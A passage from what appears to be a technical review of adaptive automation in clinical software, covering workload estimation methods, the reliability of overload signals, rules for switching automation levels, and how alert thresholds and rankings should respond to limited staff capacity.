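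Barragan and colleagues attribute the shorter window to eye tracking. That is plausible, but they also changed the participants, the task, the type of network and the testing method. A fair comparison would repeat the analysis of the second dataset with and without the eye data.

A bigger weakness is that both versions learned from labels based on the difficulty of the task, whatever the person doing it felt. A student who found the bleeding easy to handle still counted as highly loaded. Blood also changes what is on the screen, which affects where people look and may affect how much light reaches their eyes, so the classifier could have scored well partly by recognising a bleeding scene. Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't tell whether bleeding or some other concern has caused a rise in load.

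Neither result shows how the classifier would perform with a new surgeon, because its training and test data came from the same people. In the first dataset, the test data at least came from new days. In the second, each student attended one 30-minute session, and the last 20% of the data was used for testing. That is about six minutes per student, or two trials if the data stayed in order.

Students are also a poor substitute for surgeons who have controlled hundreds of bleeds. *Automated task load detection with electroencephalography* (2016) did study skilled surgeons, and reported that EEG could continuously detect changes in load as they performed simple and complex training tasks. The Purdue group later used its own classifier to trigger a robotic suction tool, but a trial of the whole system can't show whether the workload estimates were right.

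A longer window also delays the response. Thirty seconds after a vessel tears, 95 seconds of the data in a 125-second window still come from before the bleeding, while a 25-second window covers only the bleeding. The faster response matters far more to an anaesthetist than the last two or three points of accuracy.

### Logs and recent actions

Record-system logs are attractive because hospitals already have them. Each entry gives the time, user, patient and action. *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care* explains that US certification rules require this tracking for security and privacy, and that 96% of hospitals with electronic records complied by 2017.

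Estimating workload from clicks takes some guesswork. *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* estimates patient load from the number of different charts a nurse opens in a shift, and cognitive effort from the number of switches between patients. Both measures are sensible, but a nurse may open a chart out of caution, or care for a deteriorating patient for an hour without opening any chart.

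*A Precision Science Approach to Work Design*, by Keniston, Lin and colleagues, is the largest recent study to compare logs of electronic health record use with clinicians' own reports of workload. It combined a one-time survey of 420 clinicians in 12 US hospital medicine groups with six months of their log data. The log measures agreed with reported workload well enough for the researchers to recommend them for finding groups under sustained strain. However, they do not capture the variation within a shift that an adaptive tool needs to detect.

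At least one attempt to predict a clinician's state from logs has also had poor results. *Detecting Burnout Among Undergraduate Computing Students with Supervised Machine Learning* describes a study that tried to detect burnout from six months of logs on 88 trainee physicians. Given one trainee with burnout and one without, the best model would pick the one with burnout only about 60% of the time. Burnout builds up over months and is not the same as workload, so this result is more a reason for caution about logs in general than evidence against workload estimates.

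Logs of activity in the patient record can underestimate an anaesthetist's workload. When a blood vessel tears, the anaesthetist turns to the patient and stops using the computer, so a rule that equates activity in the record with workload would give a low estimate when workload is high. Logs suit jobs done mostly at a screen, such as reviewing results or prescribing on a ward.

Recent events in the task itself can give a much faster estimate. Boehm and colleagues had 46 people manage three, five or seven simulated drones whose fuel was running down. Participants checked the fuel with the mouse and clicked to refuel, while the buzzer test measured their spare capacity. The researchers tried to predict each response to the buzzer from the events of the previous three to five seconds, fitting their models on some participants and testing them on others.

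Simple events, such as a crash or a successful refuelling, predicted little. Measures of how well the person was keeping track of the fleet were much better predictors. The useful ones included how often the person had recently checked a drone low on fuel, how often they had tried to refuel one too early, and how close the whole fleet was to running out of fuel.

An operating theatre could try the same approach. Counting unresolved alarms, with more weight given to the readings closest to danger, might measure workload better than just recording that an alarm sounded. So might detecting that the anaesthetist has looked up the same blood result three times in a minute. Developers would need the buzzer only while building the model, perhaps in a simulator, and clinicians would not have to wear a device afterwards. But formulas developed for drones may not carry over to patients.

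Practice also complicates the estimate. On the second day, participants responded to the buzzer about 4% to 5% faster with the same number of drones, so the same demand took up less of their capacity. A model fitted to data from a trainee's first month may therefore overestimate their workload in the sixth.

Software can also combine behavior with a body signal. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) used skin conductance and mouse movement to predict when 32 people answering general-knowledge questions needed an explanation, and their system adjusted its threshold to each person. When the system used these predictions to time explanations, it missed 22.9% of the moments when people needed help, compared with 50.9% under control timing. People also answered correctly 62% of the time instead of 41%.

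People taking a general-knowledge quiz told the software whether they had needed help with the question, and their answers were the labels. A quiz is very different from a haemorrhage, but the same label is worth using in decision support. It may be more useful to predict than workload, since a busy anaesthetist may not need any help with the decision on the screen.

### Patients, staffing and interruptions

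Measures of task demand need no sensors and are easy to explain to staff. Held, Neumeier and Amass (2024), in *Extraneous Load, Patient Census, and Patient Acuity Correlate With Cognitive Load*, tested how well such measures track the cognitive load of 76 professionals during 32 intensive care rounds. The average round covered 12.5 patients and lasted two hours and 17 minutes. Observers counted distractions, repetitions, moments of split attention and departures from the standard way of presenting a patient, and recorded 20.5 an hour in total.

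After each round, the professionals filled in a workload questionnaire derived from the NASA-TLX:

| Change in the round | Average rise in workload score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| One more disruptive event an hour | 2.40 (0.76 to 4.04) |
| One more new patient | 5.23 (2.02 to 8.43) |
| One more higher-acuity patient | 3.35 (1.34 to 5.35) |

Held (2024), in *What Features of ICU Rounds Correlate With High Provider Cognitive Load?*, defines higher-acuity patients as those on a ventilator or on drugs to support their blood pressure. A hospital's software can count these patients and new arrivals automatically. It can't easily count interruptions, which a person in the room had to count. Two extra interruptions an hour were associated with almost as much load as a new patient. A tool that relies on the patient list would miss these interruptions and might also cause more of them.

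These associations describe averages over whole rounds. Predicting how a particular person feels is much harder, as Ketzer, Musy and colleagues (2026) found in *Nurse-perceived workload, staffing, and patient turnover*. They analysed 42,035 shifts worked by 131 nurses on five wards of a Swiss hospital. Nurses could rate the workload of a shift on a five-point scale when it ended.

As expected, the odds of a high rating were 29% higher for each patient who arrived during the shift, and lower when there were more nurses, though only 16% lower with twice the expected number. Yet a model that predicted high ratings from staffing, patient numbers, severity, arrivals and departures did little better than guessing. Given one shift with a high rating and one without, it picked the one with the high rating 59% of the time.

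Differences between individual nurses explained much of what was missing. They accounted for about 31% of the variation in ratings, while differences between wards accounted for about 1%. A statistical model that also took account of which nurse gave the rating picked the right shift 80% of the time. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers calculated it on the same data they used to fit the model, but the result still supports giving each person their own baseline. The differences between nurses may come partly from how they use a rating scale and partly from real differences in capacity.

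The Swiss data also give a rare estimate of how common high workload is. Ketzer and colleagues report high workload in 22.9% of shifts, but they counted every missing rating as "not high". A quarter of the ratings were missing, most often on night shifts. About 31% of the ratings nurses entered were high.

### How often an overload signal is right

How far clinicians can trust a workload estimator's warnings depends on how often overload occurs. Suppose an estimator detects 80% of overloaded moments (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of the others (its specificity). If an anaesthetist is overloaded 10% of the time, then in 1,000 moments the estimator would correctly flag 80 of the 100 overloaded ones. It would also wrongly flag 180 of the other 900, so only 80 of its 260 warnings, or about 31%, would be correct.

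In 100 of 1,000 workload assessments, the anaesthetist is overloaded, and the estimator detects the overload in 80. In the other 900, it gives a false signal 20% of the time, or 180 times. It therefore signals overload 260 times and is right in 80 of those, or 31%.

Now suppose overload takes up 30% of the time, perhaps because the anaesthetist works in a trauma centre. The estimator catches 240 of 300 overloaded moments and raises 140 false signals in the other 700. It is right in 240 of 380 cases, or 63%, although nothing about the estimator has changed. The general formula is:

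share of overload signals that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the proportion of time that the person is actually overloaded.

| Base rate of overload | Overload signals that are right | "Not overloaded" signals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 30% | 63% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

The last row resembles the Purdue experiments, where half the trials were hard. Laboratories often split conditions evenly because it makes training and testing easier. If hospital staff read "80% accurate" and expect four out of five warnings to be right, they are unknowingly assuming that high workload is as common in their hospital as it was in the laboratory.

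When overload is rare, reducing false signals raises the share of correct signals far more than detecting the remaining cases of overload does. At a base rate of 10%, perfect sensitivity would raise that share only from 31% to 36%, while raising specificity to 98% with sensitivity unchanged would raise it to 82%.

Converting percentages into events per hour also helps. An estimator that produces an estimate every 25 seconds produces 144 an hour. If the anaesthetist is overloaded 10% of the time, about 26 of those would be false signals of overload. The anaesthetist may never notice if each false signal only delays a message about nausea by half a minute, but if each one moves the software to level 4, it will start placing orders for someone who had plenty of time to decide.

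### Accepting an estimator

Before an estimator controls anything, the hospital should run it silently alongside normal work and compare its output with ratings or a test of spare capacity. A single accuracy figure from the vendor isn't enough. These are the checks most likely to expose a weak one:

- **New users.** Test it on clinicians whose data played no part in training. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress*, did this with 35 pilots in real aircraft. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, their best workload model scored 0.598 on unseen pilots. It scored 0.791 when training and test data came from the same pilot, but some of those data overlapped in time, and a stricter test within each pilot gave unstable results. Personal calibration isn't a guaranteed fix either. Anders, Bhaduri and Arnrich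 (2025), in *Generalised machine learning models outperform personalised models for cognitive load classification*, found that shared models did better than personal ones for ten students.

- **New days.** Calibrate on one day and test on another, including the end of a night shift. Heart signals drift with fatigue and time on task, so a baseline from the morning may be wrong by evening. Check, too, that every step of the calculation can run live. Xu and colleagues adjusted each pilot's signals using the whole recording, which is fine for a debriefing after the flight but impossible during it.

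- **New work.** An estimator trained on routine operations may fail in an emergency. *A survey of machine learning for estimating workload* concludes that existing methods have difficulty carrying over from one task to another, even when the second task is a familiar one. Test each type of work in which the tool will run.

- **Missing sensors.** Unplug them one at a time and see what the software reports. In the pilot study, the wristband's data were usable throughout, but the chest strap's were usable in only 91% of time windows overall and 87% during take-off. Xu and colleagues filled gaps with typical values from the training data. That is reasonable for research, but in a live system it could make a clinician with a loose sensor look like an average one. The estimator should be able to report "unknown".

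- **Experts who look calm.** An experienced anaesthetist may have a steady pulse during a haemorrhage because there is capacity to spare, or may have none left and simply not show it. Put senior staff through hard simulated cases with the buzzer test running. If their responses slow down while the estimate stays low, the estimator is missing overload in the people who usually get the hardest patients. Report missed overload separately for trainees and experts, since a good average can hide this.

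- **Stress without overload.** The reverse error is likelier in trainees, who may be nervous during a case they can handle. The pilots' ratings of stress and workload had a correlation of 0.63, so the two often rise together but are far from identical. Include some cases that are tense and easy, and count how often the estimator calls them overload.

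## Setting the rule that changes the level

A workload estimate changes the software's behavior only through a switching rule. The rule's designer must choose what triggers a change in the level of automation and who may make that change. They must also keep the level from jumping back and forth and decide what the software does when workload readings are unavailable.

### What sets off a change

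Clinical software can respond to the clinician's state, an event, a drop in performance, or a combination of these.

| Trigger | Example in the operating theatre | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician's state | EEG or heart rate indicates high workload | Help can arrive before mistakes begin | The signals change quickly and have other causes |
| An event | The team calls for emergency blood | Staff can see it, and auditors can check it | The same event doesn't overload everybody |
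| A drop in performance | Three alarms go unanswered | It measures something that matters in itself | The work has to get worse before help arrives |
| A combination | The team calls for blood and alarms go unanswered | One false reading can't change the level | The rule misses cases with only one of the signs |

O'Hara and Higgins review experiments on several of these triggers, mostly with students doing simplified tasks. In 2003, Sebok and colleagues gave participants help with a tracking task when their EEG indicated rising workload. The participants tracked better and reported less workload than a yoked control group, which got help on the same schedule regardless of its own workload.

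In 2009, Parasuraman and colleagues tested a performance trigger on students supervising several unmanned vehicles. Target-recognition software turned on only when a student noticed too few changes on a map. Students noticed more changes and reported a lower workload with this trigger than when the software was always on.

In a 2011 experiment by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, more automation helped whether demand was low or high. Switching it on and off hurt performance in busy periods, which the researchers attributed to the distraction of switching.

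A performance trigger is hard to defend when the first sign of trouble may be harm to a patient. A state trigger could give an earlier warning if the hospital has an estimator it trusts. For a first version, an event trigger is usually the better choice. A call for emergency blood, for example, requires no sensor on the clinician, and everyone in the room knows it has happened. This trigger doesn't distinguish a consultant with two assistants from a trainee working alone, but that hardly matters if it only delays a message about nausea.

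Combining triggers involves a trade-off that designers can calculate. Take the estimator from the previous section, which detects 80% of overloaded moments and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If the clinician is overloaded 10% of the time, 31% of its signals are right. Now add a second sign that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently:

- If the rule requires both signs, 64% of its signals are right, but it detects only 64% of overloaded moments.
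- If either sign is enough, it detects 96% of overloaded moments, but only 23% of its signals are right.

It makes sense to require both signs before the software gains authority over treatment, and to accept either one to hold a message that can safely wait. In practice, requiring both will help less than it would if their errors were independent, because errors in two signs from the same busy room are usually related.

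### A rule driven by brain activity

In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested a state trigger in realistic work. The participants were 12 student air traffic controllers in Toulouse, about 23 years old and finishing three years of training. They managed simulated traffic while talking and moving as they would on a normal shift.

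The system worked like this:

1. Nine electrodes recorded each student's EEG. Software corrected for blinks and discarded stretches that contained other interference.
2. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. From these recordings, a classifier learned which features of the student's brain waves separated the two.
3. During the test, the software calculated a workload index from two-second pieces of EEG and averaged it over 30 seconds. The researchers chose 30 seconds with controllers and other experts, as a compromise between a prompt response and too much switching.
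4. Each student had a personal threshold, which balanced missed overload against false signals in the practice recordings. The classifier was right about 75% of the time on those recordings.
5. Four display aids came on when the index was above the threshold and went off when it was below.

The aids limited alerts to critical ones, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, drew a shrinking box around aircraft at risk of collision, and hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector. None of them made decisions for the controller, so the experiment tested only a change in what the software displayed.

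Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios in random order, one with the adaptive aids and one with no aids. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. The analysis excluded the transition between them.

| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| How often the aids came on, hard against easy traffic | More often in hard traffic | 0.04 |
| EEG workload in hard traffic, with against without aids | Lower with aids | 0.04 |
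| EEG workload in easy traffic, with against without aids | No significant difference | 0.95 |
| EEG workload without aids, hard against easy traffic | Higher in hard traffic | 0.03 |
| EEG workload with aids, hard against easy traffic | No significant difference | 0.65 |
| Reaction time per aircraft, with against without aids | Faster with aids | 0.045 |
| NASA-TLX, with against without aids | No significant difference | 0.068 |

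Aricò and colleagues treat the questionnaire as confirming the EEG result, but the questionnaire result did not reach statistical significance. None of the positive results would remain significant after a standard correction for running seven tests.

Another problem with the EEG results is that the same index both switched the aids on and measured their success. The aids also changed the display, which may have altered brain activity independently of workload. Reaction time is more convincing because it is a separate measure, but it measures how quickly students used menus and buttons, not whether they kept aircraft safely apart.

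The biggest gap is that nobody worked with the aids on all the time. A clearer collision warning might also help in quiet traffic. If so, the school could install it permanently and leave out the electrodes.

### Thirty-five studies pooled

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025 and expressed each effect in standard deviations to make different scales comparable.

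| Outcome | Average improvement (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 (0.10 to 0.60) |
| Safety, including situation awareness and recovery from failures | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55) |
| Workload | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75) |

If workload scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.50 means that the average person with adaptive automation reports less workload than about 69% of people without it. State triggers had the strongest effects, followed by event triggers, while performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent effects. Johnson gives no separate figures for the three, so how much they differ is unknown. The ranking may partly reflect differences in the tasks, since different studies used different triggers.

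These averages are a poor guide to whether a hospital should make its software adaptive, because Johnson pooled studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with doing the task by hand. An improvement over manual work may show only that automation is useful. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation probably lowers workload compared with manual work but raises it compared with fixed automation. The matter isn't settled, because some of the experiments they review, including the 2009 one with unmanned vehicles, found the opposite.

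Pooling comparisons with manual work and comparisons with fixed automation could hide a large difference between them. If, hypothetically, adaptive automation improved workload by 1.1 standard deviations compared with manual work and worsened it by 0.1 compared with fixed automation, an equal mix of the two comparisons would show an average improvement of 0.50. Only the worsening of 0.1 would matter to a hospital that already has a decent fixed tool.

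Johnson's definition of "adaptive" also includes automation that the user switches, so the averages can't show whether the system or the user should control the switching.

### Who may change the level

When users switch the level themselves, the change can't surprise them. In a 2012 experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, Kidwell and colleagues had students supervise several vehicles. The students performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level than when it changed automatically in response to their performance, but their workload was higher.

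In studies published in 2012 and 2013, Sauer and colleagues compared adaptive and adaptable control under different levels of environmental stress. According to Johnson, people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more self-confident when they controlled the level of automation. Performance-triggered automation sometimes left people feeling more burdened, tired and anxious than event-triggered or user-controlled automation. In the 2012 study, no arrangement was clearly better than the others for performance on the main task in a low-stress setting.

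Johnson's explanation is that people may experience a performance trigger as a correction. That is easy to imagine in an operating theatre, where the whole team would see the software take over after a trainee's slip.

User control still relies on people to notice their own overload and find time to press the button. Letting the system change the level too can avoid this problem. In 2013, Li and colleagues tested this combination with people moving a simulated robot arm. Users could change the level themselves, and they could override changes made by a trigger based on performance. The combination generally gave better performance and lower workload than the alternatives, which included a fixed division of tasks. Participants also liked it best, but they preferred changing the level themselves to having the system change it, partly because the automatic changes sometimes confused them.

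A system can also ask or warn the clinician before it changes level. O'Hara and Higgins cite advice that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo wrote for the military in 2007. They recommended that early adaptive systems either ask permission to change or announce a change that will go ahead unless the operator stops it. An overloaded clinician may not respond, in which case a system that needs permission would stay at its current level, while one that only announces the change would go ahead with it.

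Asking the clinician for permission to hold a message about nausea interrupts at least as much as the message itself. A better idea from the same military advice is to let operators agree before a mission to what the automation may do under specified conditions. Before an operation, an anaesthetist could allow the software to hold non-urgent advice during major bleeding but not to place orders.

The rule should give the system separate permissions to do something the clinician has missed and to block something the clinician is doing. Inagaki and Sheridan suggested in 2012 that people can accept the first kind of intervention but may resist the second. Itoh and Inagaki found in a driving simulator that overriding the steering to avoid a collision worked better than warning the driver or stiffening the wheel. Drivers considered all three acceptable but rated the override lowest.

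### Showing people their own workload

Software can also display the workload and leave the decision to the team. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback* with six men in a simulated Airbus cockpit. Each worked with a partner who, unknown to him, belonged to the research team. The two shared five simple tasks, and either could offer or ask to hand over the radio.

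The display showed each person's workload as low, medium or high, with a five-minute history, and flagged moments when one person's was high and the other's was low. The men then had to decide whether to move the radio task. If a participant did nothing for a minute, the partner stepped in.

| Measure per 15-minute trial | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds of unbalanced workload, first set of starting tasks | 190 | 125 |
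| Seconds of unbalanced workload, second set of starting tasks | 212 | 161 |
| Correct offers or requests to share | 2.17 | 3.67 |
| Incorrect offers or requests to share | 0.92 | 1.33 |

Unbalanced time fell significantly and correct requests rose significantly. Incorrect requests also rose, but not significantly. Performance on the five tasks did not change significantly. Dorneich and colleagues hadn't expected it to improve, since they wanted to check that watching the display did no harm.

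The researchers set the workload by changing the speed of the tasks, and the display showed the level they had intended. This gave it an advantage over any system a hospital could buy, which would have to measure workload. The trials with the display always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although participants had trained at length beforehand.

The idea still suits medicine well. Some pilots are reluctant to admit that they are overloaded, and a neutral display makes it easier to ask for help or offer it. It could do the same for two nurses on a ward. A colleague who takes over a patient can also help much more than software that delays a message. The display does little for an anaesthetist working alone, unless someone outside the room sees it and is free to come.

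### Adding help in steps

So far the rules have been simple switches. The vehicle-processing example from *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* uses a graded rule, for a person searching with a swarm of drones:

| Estimated workload | Stage of the task | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gathering information | Makes new unread messages and search zones without drones flash |
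| Overload | Gathering information | Continues the help above |
| Overload | Analysing | Reads an unread message and marks the reported target on the map |
| Overload | Deciding | Assumes that a zone without drones is still worth searching |
| Overload | Acting | Sends drones to that zone, and carries out the inspection needed to lock a vehicle |

In the thesis, twenty-four people tested the rule. They detected a larger share of the vehicles, dealt with messages better and followed the prescribed procedures more closely than participants in an earlier experiment who had the same scenario without help. They did not neutralise significantly more vehicles.

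They spent less time under high workload, but the time they spent overloaded, when the software did the most, did not change significantly. The thesis suggests that finding more vehicles gave people more to do. If so, the software's help made them more effective without making them less busy. Differences between the two experiments could also have affected the result.

A hospital can adopt the lower steps and leave out the top one, which gives the software the most authority when the person is least able to check it. The nausea tool could hold its message when workload is high and, at overload, prepare a standard order for the clinician to approve with one tap. Each step adds a mode for staff to keep track of, so two or three steps are probably enough.

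### Why the level can flicker

The feedback loop can make the level of automation switch back and forth even when nothing about the patient has changed. On a workload scale from 0 to 1, if help turns on above 0.6 and lowers the reading by 0.15, a reading of 0.68 drops to 0.53, the help turns off, and the reading climbs back to 0.68.

Random variation near a threshold can do the same. Here is an invented series of one-minute readings:

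0.55, 0.62, 0.58, 0.63, 0.57, 0.64, 0.72, 0.61, 0.52, 0.48

With a single threshold at 0.6, help comes on in minute 2, goes off in minute 3, comes on in 4, goes off in 5, comes on in 6 and goes off in 9. That makes six changes in ten minutes. Other rules handle the same readings more calmly:

| Rule | Changes of level | Help first arrives | Minutes with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.6 | 6 | Minute 2 | 5 |
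| One threshold at 0.6, using the average of the last three readings | 4 | Minute 4 | 5 |
| On above 0.7, off below 0.5 | 2 | Minute 7 | 3 |
| Change only after two readings in a row on the other side of 0.6 | 2 | Minute 7 | 3 |

The price of stability is later help. Both of the steadiest rules make the anaesthetist wait five minutes longer than the single threshold does.

The two rules also fail in different ways. If the reading stays at 0.65 for an hour, the rule with two thresholds never switches help on, while the rule that waits for two readings switches it on in the second minute. If the reading jumps to 0.9 for one minute, the rule with two thresholds responds at once and the other does not respond at all. Designers should test a proposed rule on both kinds of case before choosing it.

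Two thresholds stop the feedback loop only if the gap between them is at least as large as the drop in workload that the help causes. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5, help that lowers a reading of 0.72 by 0.15, to 0.57, stays on, but if it lowers the reading by 0.25, to 0.47, it turns off and the switching starts again. More effective help needs a wider gap, so the designer has to measure how much the help lowers workload, perhaps in a simulator, before setting the thresholds.

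O'Hara and Higgins suggest using methods that stop industrial alarms from switching on and off repeatedly when a reading hovers around its limit. They also cite Taylor and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the simulated military vehicle and recommend a slight delay to check that a new state will last. O'Hara and Higgins found no research that gives a minimum time for a level to stay in force, so this is still a matter of judgement.

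The delay should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A nausea tool can hold a message at the first sign of high workload, because a needless hold does little harm. It should wait for several calm minutes before releasing the message, and for much stronger evidence before gaining any authority. An event trigger, such as a call for emergency blood, avoids most of the problem because it stays in force until someone cancels it.

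### When the readings stop

A sensor is likely to fail when the clinician is busiest. Aricò and colleagues had to discard stretches of EEG that contained interference, and an emergency will produce plenty of interference. If the software treats a missing reading as a sign of low workload, it may release every held message during the emergency.

The rule therefore needs its own instructions for an "unknown" estimate:

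- **When it starts.** After a fixed time without a usable reading, such as one minute, the estimate becomes "unknown".
- **At the normal level.** The software behaves like the best fixed tool. It can't raise its level on the basis of missing data.
- **While it is holding messages.** It keeps holding them until they expire or someone asks for them, and then delivers them as the fixed tool would.
- **At level 4.** It starts no new actions and alerts a named person. An order that it hasn't placed can wait, but a running infusion can't simply stop, so the designers have to specify a safe state for each action. The hand-back has risks of its own.
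- **Other controls.** The clinician's button and any event triggers continue to work, because they don't depend on the sensor.

### What the screen must show

A clinician who is wrong about the current level can make a dangerous mistake. For example, an anaesthetist may believe that the software has ordered the nausea drugs when it has only held the message, so nobody orders them and the patient goes without. O'Hara and Higgins summarise research on aircraft automation, which found that people monitor mode changes poorly and often don't know that one has occurred.

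The US nuclear regulator's design guidance calls for roles that designers define in advance, a control for changing the level of automation, and a warning before an automatic change, with enough time to override it. The screen should also show what triggered the change and what is now different.

For the nausea tool, most of this fits on one line:

> Nausea advice on hold since 10:42: major bleeding. No drugs ordered. Returns by 11:15. **Show now**

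"No drugs ordered" is the most important part of the line because it shows the anaesthetist who is still responsible for the drugs. If the sensor fails, the line should show that workload is unknown and what the software is doing in the meantime.

The warning before a change has to suit the change. A quiet line of text is enough when the software is about to hold a pop-up, because a pop-up announcing the hold would cause the kind of interruption the hold is meant to prevent. A move to level 4 needs a notice that the clinician will see and has time to act on. If the clinician has no time to read the notice, they cannot use the override, and the level should stay where it is.

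Clinicians also need a way to correct the software. The designers of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the army helicopter system, added a small display showing the software's estimate of the crew's current tasks, which the crew could correct. Eight pilots who tried it in a simulator rated their workload lower with the display, but did not rate their performance higher. In the operating theatre, the equivalent could be a button marked "I'm free", which releases the held messages and records the error for whoever maintains the workload estimator.

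The line on the screen also has to make sense to an anaesthetist who has just taken over. Anaesthetists relieve one another during long operations, and the newcomer may have a different threshold and different permissions, and may not know that the software is holding a message. The software should show the held message at the changeover and ask the newcomer to confirm the permissions before it changes its level of automation again.

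## Changing predictions, alerts and explanations

The designer has to decide which parts of the software's output will change when the switching rule detects a busy period. Deterioration alerts on a hospital ward are a better example than nausea advice, because many patients share a few nurses. For these alerts, the software estimates each patient's risk of a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care, and alerts a response team when that risk passes a threshold.

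| Part of the output | May it change with workload? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | No | It changes only with information that helps to predict the outcome |
| Timing | Yes | Every held message has an expiry time |
| Order | Yes | No patient stays at the bottom indefinitely |
| Alert threshold | Yes | Above a fixed level of risk, the alert always goes out |
| Length of explanation | Yes | The full reasons stay one tap away |
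| Who receives the case | Yes | A named person has to accept it |

### Why the risk must stay fixed

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 30% and the software alerts at 20%. A developer could reduce alerts on short-staffed shifts by halving every displayed risk, so that this patient appears at 15%, or by raising the threshold to 40%. Both changes produce the same alerts. But if the displayed risks are halved, a nurse who saw 30% yesterday and sees 15% today may conclude that the patient is improving, when only the staffing has changed.

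Halving the figure also distorts any check of its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 15% of the patients it puts at 15% risk deteriorate. Suppose the system displays 15% for 100 patients on normal shifts and for another 100 on short-staffed shifts, when the model's actual estimate is 30%. If the underlying model is right, about 15 of the first group and 30 of the second will deteriorate, or 22.5% overall. An auditor would conclude that the model underestimates risk and might adjust it unnecessarily. The discrepancy could also hide a real decline in the model's accuracy.

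Staffing can affect a patient's true risk, since a nurse with too many patients may notice a problem late. A developer can therefore include staffing in the model if it improves the predictions in testing. But such a model would probably show higher risks on a short-staffed shift, the opposite of what someone trying to cut alerts wants.

Even when the predicted risk doesn't change with workload, a changing alert threshold makes it harder to check predictions against outcomes. Patients who trigger an alert get treatment that may prevent the outcome, and more patients get this treatment on quiet shifts, so the model may appear to overestimate risk on those shifts. The software should store each prediction with the alert threshold used and whether anyone responded.

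### Capacity and the alert threshold

If a team could answer every alert, the threshold would depend only on how much a true case is worth compared with the harm of a false alarm. A common way to score this is net benefit, which *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* defines as:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the predicted risk at which a clinician would act. If p is 20%, the last factor is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one true case.

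Suppose a ward has 100 patients and a team that can answer only 8 alerts. A threshold of 20% gives 20 alerts, of which 8 are true cases, while a higher threshold gives 8 alerts, of which 5 are true cases.

| Approach | True cases answered | False alarms answered | Net benefit per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, if the team could answer all 20 | 8 | 12 | 5.0 |
| Low threshold, 8 answered in random order | 3.2 on average | 4.8 on average | 2.0 |
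| High threshold, all 8 answered | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Low threshold, the 8 highest risks answered first | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |

The low threshold is better when staff are unlimited. If staff can make only 8 visits and the alerts are not ranked, it does less than half as well as the high threshold, because each true case has only an 8 in 20 chance of a visit.

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines realized net benefit as the net benefit that a hospital can achieve under such limits, and gives formulas for it. The table uses this idea in its simplest form, applying the standard formula only to the alerts that the team answers.

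Singh and colleagues distinguish an absolute limit, such as three available intensive care beds, from a relative one, such as surgical beds that staff can convert for very high-risk patients. Converting beds recovers some of the lost benefit but carries a higher penalty for false positives. On the invented ward, the equivalent might be calling a nurse from another unit, but only for the sickest patients. A hospital can do this calculation before the model guides any care, to avoid buying alerts that its staff can't act on.

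*Regression discontinuity threshold optimization* gives a general version of the problem, which is to find the threshold c that does the following:

maximise ∫ π(x) p(x) dx, subject to N ∫ p(x) dx ≤ B, with both integrals running from c to the highest score

In this formula, x is a patient's score, π(x) is the expected benefit of treating someone with that score, p(x) describes how common each score is, N is the number of patients, and B is the budget, which for the ward is the number of patients the team can see. If benefit rises with risk, the solution is to use the clinical threshold whenever the team can answer all the alerts it produces, and otherwise to raise the threshold until the expected number of alerts equals B.

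The weakness of basing the threshold on the expected number of alerts is that the actual number varies from hour to hour. If alerts arrive independently at an average of 8 an hour, more than 8 will arrive in about 41% of hours. In many hours, fewer than 8 will arrive, and the team will have time for patients whose alerts the threshold has suppressed.

### Ranking instead of silencing

Ranking the long list works in both busy and quiet hours. A team with time for only the top 8 patients sees the same 8 that the high threshold would pick, so it still finds 5 true cases. The other 12 patients, including the remaining 3 true cases, stay visible, so a team with time for ten visits can see two more. Nobody has to estimate workload or design a switching rule, because the team's pace determines how far down the list it gets. For alerts that go to a shared list, an adaptive threshold therefore has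 to outperform this fixed ranking.

With a ranked list, a better model can help more patients without adding visits. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a way to simulate this, using a small example in which a provider sees the two highest-ranked patients each day to prevent readmissions. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, the researchers applied the method to emergency department data from UCLA's Ronald Reagan Medical Center. Given one patient who would be readmitted and one who wouldn't, the better of two models ranked the first higher 85% of the time, compared with 73% for the other. In the simulation, the provider saw roughly the same number of patients with either model under each work schedule, but the better model produced significantly higher expected savings.

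A ranked list doesn't help if every item on it also sets off an alarm. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of wearable monitors, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive effects and 4 found mixed effects. Some staff disabled or avoided the alarms altogether. On the invented ward, the few highest-ranked patients could trigger a page, while the rest would only appear on a screen.

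The patient ranked ninth also needs protection, since new arrivals may keep pushing them down the list. A time limit helps. For example, an alert still unanswered after 30 minutes could go to a second team.

### Repeated alerts

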